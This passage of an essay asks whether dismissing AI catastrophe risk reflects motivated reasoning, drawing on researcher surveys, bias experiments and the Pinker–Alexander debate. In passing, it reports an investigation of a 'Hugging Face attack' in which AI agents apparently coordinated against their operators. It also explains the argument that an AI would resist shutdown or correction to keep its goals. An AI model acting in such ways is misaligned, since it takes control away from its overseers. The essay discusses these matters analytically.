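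The other half of the net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a less than 5% chance. This low estimate could be why they were optimists, or their optimism could have made the worst outcomes seem unlikely. Their answers don't show which explanation is right.

Critics have questioned whether worried researchers were more likely to take part in the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some asked respondents to assume that machines would outperform people. If many sceptics also declined, the survey would overstate researchers' concern. But the assumption Dietterich disliked helps separate expectations about AI's capabilities from fear of harm.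 When everyone imagines the same powerful machines, their answers can't differ because some people expect weaker machines than others.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, responds to the worry about participation. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Among those who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of AI smarter than people, the median chance given for extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. Committed campaigners are very unlikely to have produced that figure. People might instead answer 5% when they have no real estimate, and Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough.

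Grace also compared groups that responded to the survey at different rates. People who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than others did, and gave a higher median chance of extinction or disempowerment. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. In both comparisons, the group that expected more from AI also feared more harm from it, a pattern also seen among Field's safety researchers. These are averages for groups that differ in many other ways, so they are only weak evidence of how individuals reason.

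A second large survey found the same combination in individuals. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Half of the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Asked what worried them most about AI, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, against 1% of those who did not. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). But they were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

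People who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to have catastrophe in mind and more eager to speed up AI development. Perhaps these were mostly different people, with a minority who were worried and a majority who wanted faster progress. Some may hold both views because they think someone will build AGI anyway and a responsible group should get there first. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and "inevitable" could mean in five years or in a hundred, so their question only loosely measures expectations about AI capabilities.

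Across the whole sample, only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, and it does show how few researchers put extinction first. But it is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives it a 5% chance may reasonably worry more about fraud and propaganda that they can already see.

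As a rough measure of outright dismissal, only 1.4% of respondents said in their free-text answers that nothing worried them. One of them explained, "Nothing, it's just a software", which suggests that this person expected too little of AI to fear it. Another 1% worried that progress might slow down. The difference between sectors is a better candidate for discounting. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none of them named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. Company researchers have a stake in the matter because their employers build and run data centres. But they were more likely than university researchers to worry about AI's effect on jobs (9% against 7%), which is also an uncomfortable subject for their employers.

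Both surveys have low response rates. Grace's team got answers from 15% of the people they contacted. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 7.6% of those invited began the questionnaire and 4.3% ended up in the analysis, which is why O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6% and Grace gives it as 4%. Both surveys also predate the AI agents of 2026. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. But that is an opinion about policy, which people can hold because they worry about jobs or fraud as well as extinction.

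*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The company researchers took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. Yet 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research, which would drive such growth, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They most often raised concerns that a few companies might gain too much power and that progress might speed up out of public view.

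### Comparing experts, forecasters and the public

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in the same survey how capable they expected AI to become and how optimistic they were about the outcomes. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. The first row of the table uses a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of human beings a 10.

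| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact of AI by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

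Here the groups who expected more from AI were also more hopeful about it. This may not contradict the surveys of researchers, because group averages can hide the opposite pattern among individuals. Even if the people in each group who expected the most powerful AI were the gloomiest, experts as a whole could still be more hopeful than the public, because they use AI more, understand it better or have safer jobs. The published summary gives only group results, so it can't show whether individuals with high expectations tend to be hopeful or fearful.

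The experts' greater hope also did not lead them to deny every harm. They were just as pessimistic as the public about personal relationships, but far more positive about problem-solving, with 73% expecting AI to make people better at it, compared with 49% of the public. A general fondness for AI would have made the experts more positive than the public on both questions. They seem to have considered the questions separately, or at least their fondness had limits.

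The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so expected this to happen by about 2050. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Field's definition concerns only research, so the same expert might well give an earlier date under it. Surveys that appear to disagree about expected capabilities sometimes just use different definitions.

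### How attitudes affect the reading of results

Discounting a report of harm happens while people read it, but surveys record only what people conclude. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested for such discounting directly. They showed adults in Germany small tables of figures and asked which of two procedures had done better. Each table had one correct answer, which people could find with one simple comparison.

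In the first study, with 1,692 participants, the figures concerned applications for residents' parking permits. One version looked like this, except that participants did not see the last column:

| Who processed the applications | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 | 83% |

The clerks have more satisfied applicants, so they look better at a glance. But they also handled more applications, and the AI has the higher proportion of satisfied applicants. In another version, Hemesath and Tepe swapped the figures so that the clerks did better. In two further versions, they kept the figures but replaced the labels with "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". They assigned the versions at random. The neutral labels served as a check, because feelings about AI should not affect a comparison between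 two unnamed towns.

A second study, with 2,464 participants, used the same method for two more serious subjects. One table compared the safety of self-driving and conventional cars, counting test drives with and without a failure that put lives at risk. The other compared AI with psychiatric experts at predicting whether prisoners would commit another serious crime after early release. The researchers dropped a fourth case, on detecting tumours, because they had accidentally reversed some of its labels.

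Before showing any tables, Hemesath and Tepe gave participants a standard questionnaire on how positive and how negative they felt about AI. Its items covered AI's usefulness and errors, and whether participants found it exciting or sinister. The researchers also asked separately whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. They then worked out how well the correct answer to each table suited each participant's views.

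Attitudes to AI had a large effect on accuracy. In the parking case, people whose attitudes strongly matched the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw the neutral labels, and people whose attitudes strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely. The effect was similarly strong for self-driving cars. For prisoners, an unwelcome answer reduced accuracy, but a welcome one did not clearly improve it. Attitudes to AI made no difference with neutral labels, so the effect cannot come from AI's admirers or critics being worse at arithmetic.

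Opinions about regulation mattered much less. They had no clear effect in the parking case and a slight effect in the car case. The researchers advise caution about the car result because these opinions also made a small difference with the neutral labels, where they should have made none. The effect was clearer only in the prisoner case, where people whose view of regulation conflicted with the correct answer were up to 15 points less likely to give it. Hemesath and Tepe found stronger effects when they measured the same preference with a different statement (that each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves), so the weak result may partly reflect the choice of statement.

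A wish could produce these errors through Gilovich's double standard. At first glance, the table of four numbers always seems to support the wrong answer. Participants who like that answer may stop there, while those who dislike it may look again, do the division and discover that it is wrong.

But an honest guess could produce the same errors. Participants chose between two answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and in the parking study they were right only 52% of the time. Many evidently did not work out the proportions. Someone who cannot make sense of a table, and who believes that computers make fewer mistakes than clerks, may well choose the computer. That person is relying on a prior belief, possibly a sensible one, and may have no wish for AI to win. The attitude questionnaire mixes beliefs about AI's performance with feelings about it, so it cannot separate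 the two explanations.

Hemesath and Tepe recognise a related problem, that some participants may have given the table less weight because they did not trust its source. They suggest a follow-up in which the same figures come from either an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank. But the participants had to say which procedure did better "based on this information". A person who thinks the figures are wrong can still report correctly what they show, and failing to do so is a mistake whatever its cause.

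The study also doesn't show which side is more biased, because its measure pools people who like AI with people who dislike it and groups their responses by whether the answer suits their view. It would be wrong to cite these results as proof that enthusiasts ignore accidents without adding that critics probably misjudge successes in the same way. More educated participants got more answers right overall, but the researchers found no substantial difference in bias by education or between the political left and right.

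The car table is the most relevant of the three to a dispute about extinction, because it is a report of harm. It is also much simpler than any report on the behaviour of AI agents. If attitudes can change how people read four numbers, they could plausibly have more influence over how people read a long investigation that requires judgment throughout. The participants were members of the public, though, and experts might make fewer errors with the table.

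### Liking a technology and judging its risks

A simpler process called the affect heuristic could explain much of this. It is a mental shortcut in which people consult their feelings about something instead of examining its risks and benefits one by one. If they like a technology, they judge its benefits to be high and its risks low, and if they dislike it, they do the reverse. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power, but not both. People who learned that the benefits were high often lowered their estimate of the risks, although they had learned nothing new about the risks.

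The affect heuristic differs slightly from motivated reasoning. Someone using it doesn't have to want a particular conclusion and may just treat a good feeling about a technology as evidence that it is safe. An observer may not be able to tell the two apart. The heuristic works poorly for powerful technologies because the features that make them useful often make them dangerous too. For example, an AI agent that can find and repair weaknesses in a hospital's software can probably also find weaknesses for a criminal to exploit.

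Feelings about AI in general seem to spread to particular uses of it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 people in Germany about public policy discussions in which either AI or human staff would do jobs such as checking facts, summarising arguments and keeping order. Each participant read descriptions of six jobs, three done by AI and three by people, assigned at random. On average, participants were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the job than when people did, and expected the discussion to be of lower quality. Both differences were smaller among people who saw large benefits from AI for society and larger among those who saw large risks. The researchers had asked about benefits and risks in fields such as the economy, international security and threats to human existence, which have little to do with summarising a discussion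 about local policy.

The affect heuristic could explain that, but so could ordinary inference. Someone who thinks AI often gets facts wrong has reason to worry about it in the economy and to not want it checking facts in a public meeting. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch randomly assigned the jobs to AI or people, so they can show that mentioning AI changed the ratings. But they did not randomly assign participants' opinions about AI, so they cannot show that those opinions caused the difference between participants.

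If feelings explained everything, few people would see AI as both very beneficial and very risky. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard checked for this in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which they compared with a survey of the public. They sorted people into five types by how they saw AI's risks and benefits, and O’Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

| Type | AI scientists | Public |
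|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent, and it was twice the size of the positive group. The ambivalent scientists did not let liking AI make them dismiss its risks, or fearing it make them dismiss its benefits. The positive group fits the heuristic better, and it was almost five times as common among scientists as among the public, but some of those scientists may have examined the risks carefully and found them small. The 2024 survey shows a similar pattern. In it, 87% of AI researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or equaled its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate poll. Yet researchers and the public chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the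 use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers differed mainly in seeing more benefits.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, is a real report of harm. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted this outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published its own technical account.

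Dario Amodei is a clear example of someone who expects AI to be both very powerful and very beneficial. He took the attack seriously and warned that a far worse one could follow within a year. He may have had more than one motive for the warning, since he runs a competitor of OpenAI and wants regulation. Still, his response shows that not everyone with high hopes for AI ignores bad news about it.

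Labels such as Futrelle's "deniers" and Sacks's "panic" reveal little about how either of them weighed the evidence. Sacks's advice to the companies to slow down is more informative, since it would be strange from someone who thought nothing had gone wrong.

The fullest reaction came from the side concerned about AI risk. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the events were "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels at once than he had thought possible. He thought that if someone had posted the story as fiction on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for years, readers would have dismissed it as too neat a match for their fears.

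A successful prediction should count in favour of those who made it, but how much depends on what the other side expected. If sceptics had said that AI agents would never coordinate against their operators' wishes, the attack would be strong evidence against them. But the founders of Mechanize expected engineers to find and fix problems while AI systems were still too weak to take over, so a serious but limited attack, followed by an investigation and repairs, is also roughly what they would expect. The two sides disagree about whether the repairs will work, and whether they will still work on much more capable agents. Someone who holds the founders' view can therefore take METR's findings seriously and change their estimate of the risk of extinction only a little.

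Mowshowitz's reaction deserves the same scrutiny as a sceptic's. The day before, he had reviewed OpenAI's account of the same attack and been disappointed. He credited the company with one important new piece of information and some sensible plans for improvement, but thought it had mostly confirmed what people already knew and had reflected too little on its decisions and safety culture. He was far more impressed by the outside report, which was also the more alarming of the two. A critic could see a double standard here, like that of the readers who found fault only with the studies of capital punishment they disliked. Another simple explanation is that OpenAI was reporting on its own failure and had reasons to say less. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had mostly failed to answer the questions people cared about most. A reader with no fear of AI could check this by listing those questions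 and looking for answers in both reports.

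## Is dismissing AI risk motivated reasoning?

Surveys and experiments describe groups, but people usually aim the accusation at individuals. They say that a particular researcher, executive or public intellectual waves away the chance of an AI catastrophe because he or she would rather it were not real. As an argument, the accusation has four premises:

1. The people who dismiss the risk have a motive for dismissing it.
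2. Motives of that kind change what people believe.
3. The reasoning of those who dismiss the risk shows signs of a motive.
4. Ignorance, different starting assumptions and good arguments do not explain the dismissal equally well.

The risk at issue is catastrophe, up to human extinction. Many people accused of dismissing it through motivated reasoning accept that AI does smaller harms. Their accusers often argue only that they have a motive to dismiss the risk, but a motive that could have influenced someone's view may not have done so.

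### Where the charge comes from

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes this charge in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which compares doubt about AI risk with climate change denial and describes an "obvious conflict of interest" among AI researchers, technology executives and companies. Their income, funding, reputation and stock options depend on their freedom to develop AI, and they reasonably fear that admitting any danger could lead to extra costs, a slowdown or a ban. He cites as precedents the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe for years and the oil companies that rejected concern about the climate.

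Those precedents are poor examples of motivated reasoning. Yampolskiy adds that the oil companies knew the truth, and someone who knows the truth and denies it is lying. Scientists could also measure the effects of cigarettes and fossil fuels, whereas nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist. Yampolskiy accepts this difference and reserves "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing systems. He calls doubt about future systems "skepticism" because the evidence is weaker.

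Pride could be a motive too. Yampolskiy quotes Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, as suggesting that some people reject information about superintelligence, even if it is true, because machines able to outperform humans threaten their sense of self-worth. Baum also distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, from politicised scepticism, which serves some other purpose. Politicised scepticism need not involve self-deception, since a lobbyist can spread doubts without sharing them. Baum thought much of the existing scepticism looked like honest debate, and worried mainly that others could use it politically.

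Stuart Russell makes a narrower charge in *Human Compatible* (2019). He says that when he explains AI risk to technical audiences, some listeners deny that the problem is real, some accept it but argue against working on it, and some propose an instant solution. According to Russell, some of the denials come from "what might charitably be described as wishful thinking", while others are more substantial. Because he criticizes particular reasons, readers can check the charge by examining them.

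In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey under the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". They later concede that they cannot in good faith say whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive. The concession fits their method better, because they collected arguments, and one can rarely tell from an argument alone why someone holds it.

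### Do those who dismiss the risk have a motive?

Many people in the AI industry plainly have a motive to dismiss AI risk. Yampolskiy reports that after a paper on deliberately malicious AI came out, some senior researchers contacted its authors because they worried it would affect the development and funding of AI research. This is direct evidence that an interest affected what these researchers wanted others to publish, but not evidence of what they believed about the danger. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, also have a motive. They begin their essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world, and people accused of that have good reason to hope their critics are wrong.

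Other prominent doubters have no such stake. In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, responded to the television interview in which Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said humanity might be gone within five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about that scenario. He also insists that AI is already doing harm and defends Coxon against false stories about his career and politics, and none of these positions helps AI companies escape regulation.

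A motive that both sides share cannot explain why they disagree. Marcus has a reason to defend his views, since his reputation rests partly on having stressed what AI cannot do, but so does anyone who has published an opinion, including those who warn about AI. Fear doesn't explain the disagreement either, because nearly everyone would prefer humanity to survive.

People have different financial stakes in AI, but those stakes do not neatly separate the worried from the unworried. Amodei has an enormous financial stake in AI and issues some of the direst warnings. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. He reports that more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted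 safety research to get higher priority. These researchers have built careers on AI, yet most of them do not dismiss the risk, although they might worry more if their careers did not depend on AI.

Interested parties can also promote doubts that they did not create. Johnston alleges that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying attacks on people who warn about AI, but concedes that well-funded groups spread the warnings too. If the allegation is right, it helps explain why the public hears so much from certain sceptics, but those sceptics may have reached their views before anyone promoted them.

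### Can an interest change what someone believes?

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students negotiated over a lawsuit in which the victim of a road accident claimed $100,000. One student played the victim and the other the defendant, and both read the same file. Before negotiating, each guessed what a judge would award and could earn a small cash bonus for accuracy.

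When the students knew their roles before reading the file, those playing the victim guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the defendant, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of the pairs failed to settle. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so the students' interests must have caused the difference. The effect of timing suggests that those interests influenced the students largely by changing how they read the file.

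This part of the experiment carries over well to AI researchers because many of them choose their careers before they study the arguments about catastrophe, which makes them more like the students who knew their roles first. The evidence about AI is also long and ambiguous, as the file was. In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and the gap fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700. An AI researcher could easily try the same exercise.

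Other parts carry over less well. Nobody assigns AI researchers to their jobs at random, and someone who thinks AI is safe is more likely to take such a job, so the opinion may come before the interest. The researchers also have a strong reason to want the right answer, since an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. But that reason may have little effect, because one person's opinion hardly changes the chance of extinction, while it could well affect that person's job.

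The best data on whether funding affects research come from medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues in 2017. The review pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. For findings about harm, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

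Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks of method. The bias may come from other practices, for example comparing a drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished, and a company can do either without any scientist holding a false belief. The review is therefore better evidence about the reports AI companies publish on their own products than about what their researchers privately think. Independent scientists can also run another trial of the same drug, a safeguard that the dispute over extinction lacks.

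Even where an interest biases someone's judgment, the bias may be too small to explain outright dismissal. Suppose the argument for catastrophe has five steps, and an impartial reader gives each step an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. Thaler's participants trusted welcome political messages nine percentage points more than unwelcome ones. If a reluctant reader takes nine points off every step, the result falls to 18%, which is much lower but still alarming. To reach 1%, the reader would have to give each step only about 40%. Years of selective reading might have that effect, but the experiments do not show it. An eager reader who adds a little to every step will overestimate the danger in the same way.

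### The exchange between Alexander and Pinker

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has expressed doubts about AI catastrophe in print since at least 2018, so we can look for signs of motive over time. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, tired of hearing people like himself called paranoid, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that formal debates reward clever put-downs and that bets should be on verifiable predictions, not on an audience's vote. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but repeated that most scenarios of doom are "preposterous", which he considered an attack on an idea, not a person.

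Pinker also gave four arguments. The first is that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In October, Alexander (2026) replied with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which lists Pinker's past expectations about AI. Alexander dates the first to 2019, around the time of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In 2022 the two men joined a discussion of simple problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not solve, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 solved them. In 2023 Pinker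 noted that that year's models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

Alexander wrote, "at this point I feel like you're just being stubborn". He accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below human ability. He also disputes that intelligence is only a collection of separate skills. Animals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

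Pinker's lengthy reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a forecast of Alexander's instead of his own. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and in one of its endings an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker points out that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, the year *AI 2027* had given as most likely, was about six weeks away. But the killing in the passage Pinker quotes happens in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would count against the scenario's schedule without settling whether its ending could happen.

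In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) gives a satirical account of the rest of the quarrel in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. In this account, Pinker calls Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points" and takes comfort that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over that power themselves. Robbins notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want regulation, and concludes that they differ only about the nature of the machine.

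The two men therefore emphasised different questions. Alexander's list concerns how capable AI would become, while Pinker's reply begins with whether AI will exterminate us. Someone can be badly wrong about capability, admit it, and still find extinction very unlikely. Suppose a sceptic in 2019 gave a 20% chance that AI would far surpass people, and a 1% chance of extinction if it did. That makes the risk 0.2%. If later progress persuades the sceptic that such AI is 80% likely, the risk quadruples to 0.8%. The sceptic may still call doom preposterous, so people who listen only for that word will miss the change in the estimate.

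This defence does not cover all of Pinker's arguments. His first is about capability, and AI's progress has weakened the claim that a system good at some problems will remain bad at others. The claim that knowledge requires experiment has held up better, since solving mathematical problems does not show that a model can discover a new drug without testing it. Pinker also argues against a more extreme view than Alexander's, whose argument requires AI to become more intelligent than people but not all-knowing.

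It is also hard to infer a motive from the failed predictions, because so many people made the same mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd's own forecasts were too low, although critics had accused him of falling for company hype when he published them. In a 2022 tournament that Williams describes, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters have no obvious stake in AI being weak. If people with and without a motive were about equally likely to underestimate AI, the error has a likelihood ratio close to one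 and is almost no evidence of a motive.

We would learn more about Pinker's reasoning from a failure to learn from repeated errors than from the errors themselves. Alexander calls that failure stubbornness, which means clinging to a belief, not wanting it to be true. Pinker has no evident financial interest in the answer, though he has an old position to defend. Williams, who has interviewed Pinker, counts him among the "responsible" sceptics who accept how fast AI is improving. On this evidence, a mistaken theory of intelligence explains Pinker's record about as well as a motive does.

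The two could settle more of this by following Pinker's suggestion about bets. Pinker could name an achievement that would make him think extinction substantially more likely, and Alexander could name a date by which, if nothing terrible had happened, he would lower his estimate. If either man lost such a bet and didn't change his view, that would be much better evidence of bias than anything in the letters.

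### Ignorance and different starting points

Many of the reasons for scepticism that Yampolskiy himself lists involve no motive. He describes commentators with no training in the subject, AI researchers without expertise in safety, people who have not read the literature, and people who have met only weak versions of the argument. Field found that many machine learning experts know little about central ideas in AI safety, which supports this part of the list.

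Readers of an earlier debate suspected that Pinker belonged there too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who hosted it, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that Pinker and several others had been more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander had been more impressed by its abilities. Pinker had also mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In the comments, one admirer was sad that Pinker had argued for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence, under which an AI would avoid being switched off simply to finish its task.

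Ignorance explained the dismissal of AI risk better in 2022 than it does now, after four more years of public argument. But people can hear an argument many times and still mistake it for a different one. In November 2026, Shermer introduced an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power (Shermer 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*). That question matters if AI must crave power to be dangerous, but it matters much less if power is useful for most tasks.

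Sceptics may also start from a lower probability. Williams argues that extraordinary things rarely happen, and that superintelligence within a few years would bring the largest and fastest change in human history. That is a reasonable place to start. The doubtful reader who began at 5% showed how different starting points can keep two people far apart even when they see the same evidence. But sceptics who ask for strong evidence because they started low still have to take it into account when it comes.

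### Which objections answer the argument?

The remaining alternative to motivated reasoning is that sceptics have good arguments, and philosophers have begun to examine the popular ones. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) first lay out the case that sceptics have to answer. It runs roughly as follows. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do. An AI with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. It may improve itself until it is far more capable than people. When people discover that it is not doing what they intended, it will resist correction, and by then they will be unable to overpower it.

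An objection answers this argument if it gives a reason to doubt one of the steps, or to doubt that all of them are true together. If the objection could be correct and every step still true, it doesn't address the argument.

| Objection | What it gives a reason to doubt |
|---|---|
| Intelligence is a set of limited mechanisms | That AI will become far more capable than people |
| Intelligence does not bring a desire for power | That AI will resist correction, if resistance requires such a desire |
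| People will have chances to step in along the way | That people will be unable to regain control |
| The argument depends on too many assumptions | That all the steps are true together |
| The real danger is what people do with AI | That AI will be dangerous on its own |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | None of the steps |
| The people who warn are paranoid | None of the steps |

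The objection that people will have chances to intervene is probably the strongest. Swoboda and colleagues call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The Mechanize founders give a detailed version, in which AI spends a long period between being powerless and being unstoppable. The objection disputes a specific step in the argument for AI risk, and it can be tested against events. It gains some support each time engineers find and repair a dangerous fault. It would lose support if AI systems learned to hide their faults, or if companies kept finding faults and released the systems anyway.

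Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has complained that predictions of doom involve a long chain of ifs, any of which could fail. Pinker similarly criticized chains of abstract reasoning that add "one dubious assumption after another", in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). The objection is sound but incomplete. Five steps that are 80% likely each still leave a one-in-three chance of disaster, so the objector has to say which steps are improbable and why. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI is already harmful, that the danger grows as machines become more sophisticated, and that even a harmless machine could cause disaster in the wrong hands. They assert that the danger will grow without showing that any particular step is likely. Yampolskiy gives a better answer in the earlier paper, where he argues that there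 are many routes to disaster and that the others remain possible if a step in one of them fails.

One of those other routes, deliberate misuse, weakens the objection that the real danger is people, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. They describe an AI system built to design medicines that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. A person who wanted to kill on a vast scale could use such a system even if the AI had no goals of its own. If people are the danger, powerful AI makes them more dangerous, so the objection mostly changes the source of the risk.

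Swoboda and colleagues examine the Distraction Argument in more detail. Its supporters say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and draws attention to the future, all at the expense of people whom AI harms now. Swoboda and colleagues find the evidence for this weak. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Academics, politicians and campaigners signed the best-known statement on extinction alongside the executives.

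Even if talk of extinction distracts people, that is no reason to think extinction is unlikely. The Distraction Argument is about which problems deserve attention, and it can be a good argument for someone who has already concluded on other grounds that the risk is tiny. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, uses it this way. She first says it is very unlikely that AI could destroy humanity, and doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She then adds that the subject takes attention from more important ones.

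Someone who uses evasive rhetoric can also give real answers. Yampolskiy takes several insults to AI safety researchers, including "AI weenies", from the web developer Maciej Ceglowski. Yet in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, Ceglowski begins by setting out the premises of the argument for doom, because he thinks enough people take it seriously for it to deserve a response. Yampolskiy counts web developers as non-experts, but this doesn't answer what Ceglowski says about the premises.

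The charge of motivated reasoning is most plausible when someone with a stake relies on an objection that avoids the argument. Nick Clegg came close to this as Meta's president of global affairs, when he said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention. But he also doubted speculative predictions about what AI will be able to do, which does address the argument, and Mitchell makes much the same case without working for an AI company. An accuser would need more specific evidence that a company's interest lay behind such a statement, for example that the company cited present harms as its reason for ignoring extinction and then opposed the rules that would reduce those harms.

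## Do those who warn about AI have motives of their own?

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe accuse those who warn about it of having their own motives. They say that the warnings advertise AI products, distract the public from present harms, win rules that shut out competitors, bring advocates money and status, or appeal to people who like to imagine the end of the world. Critics often make several of these charges at once, but a charge that is true of a company may be false of a professor, and each charge would leave different evidence. If the warnings are advertising, investors should respond well to them. If the companies want to shut out competitors, they should ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

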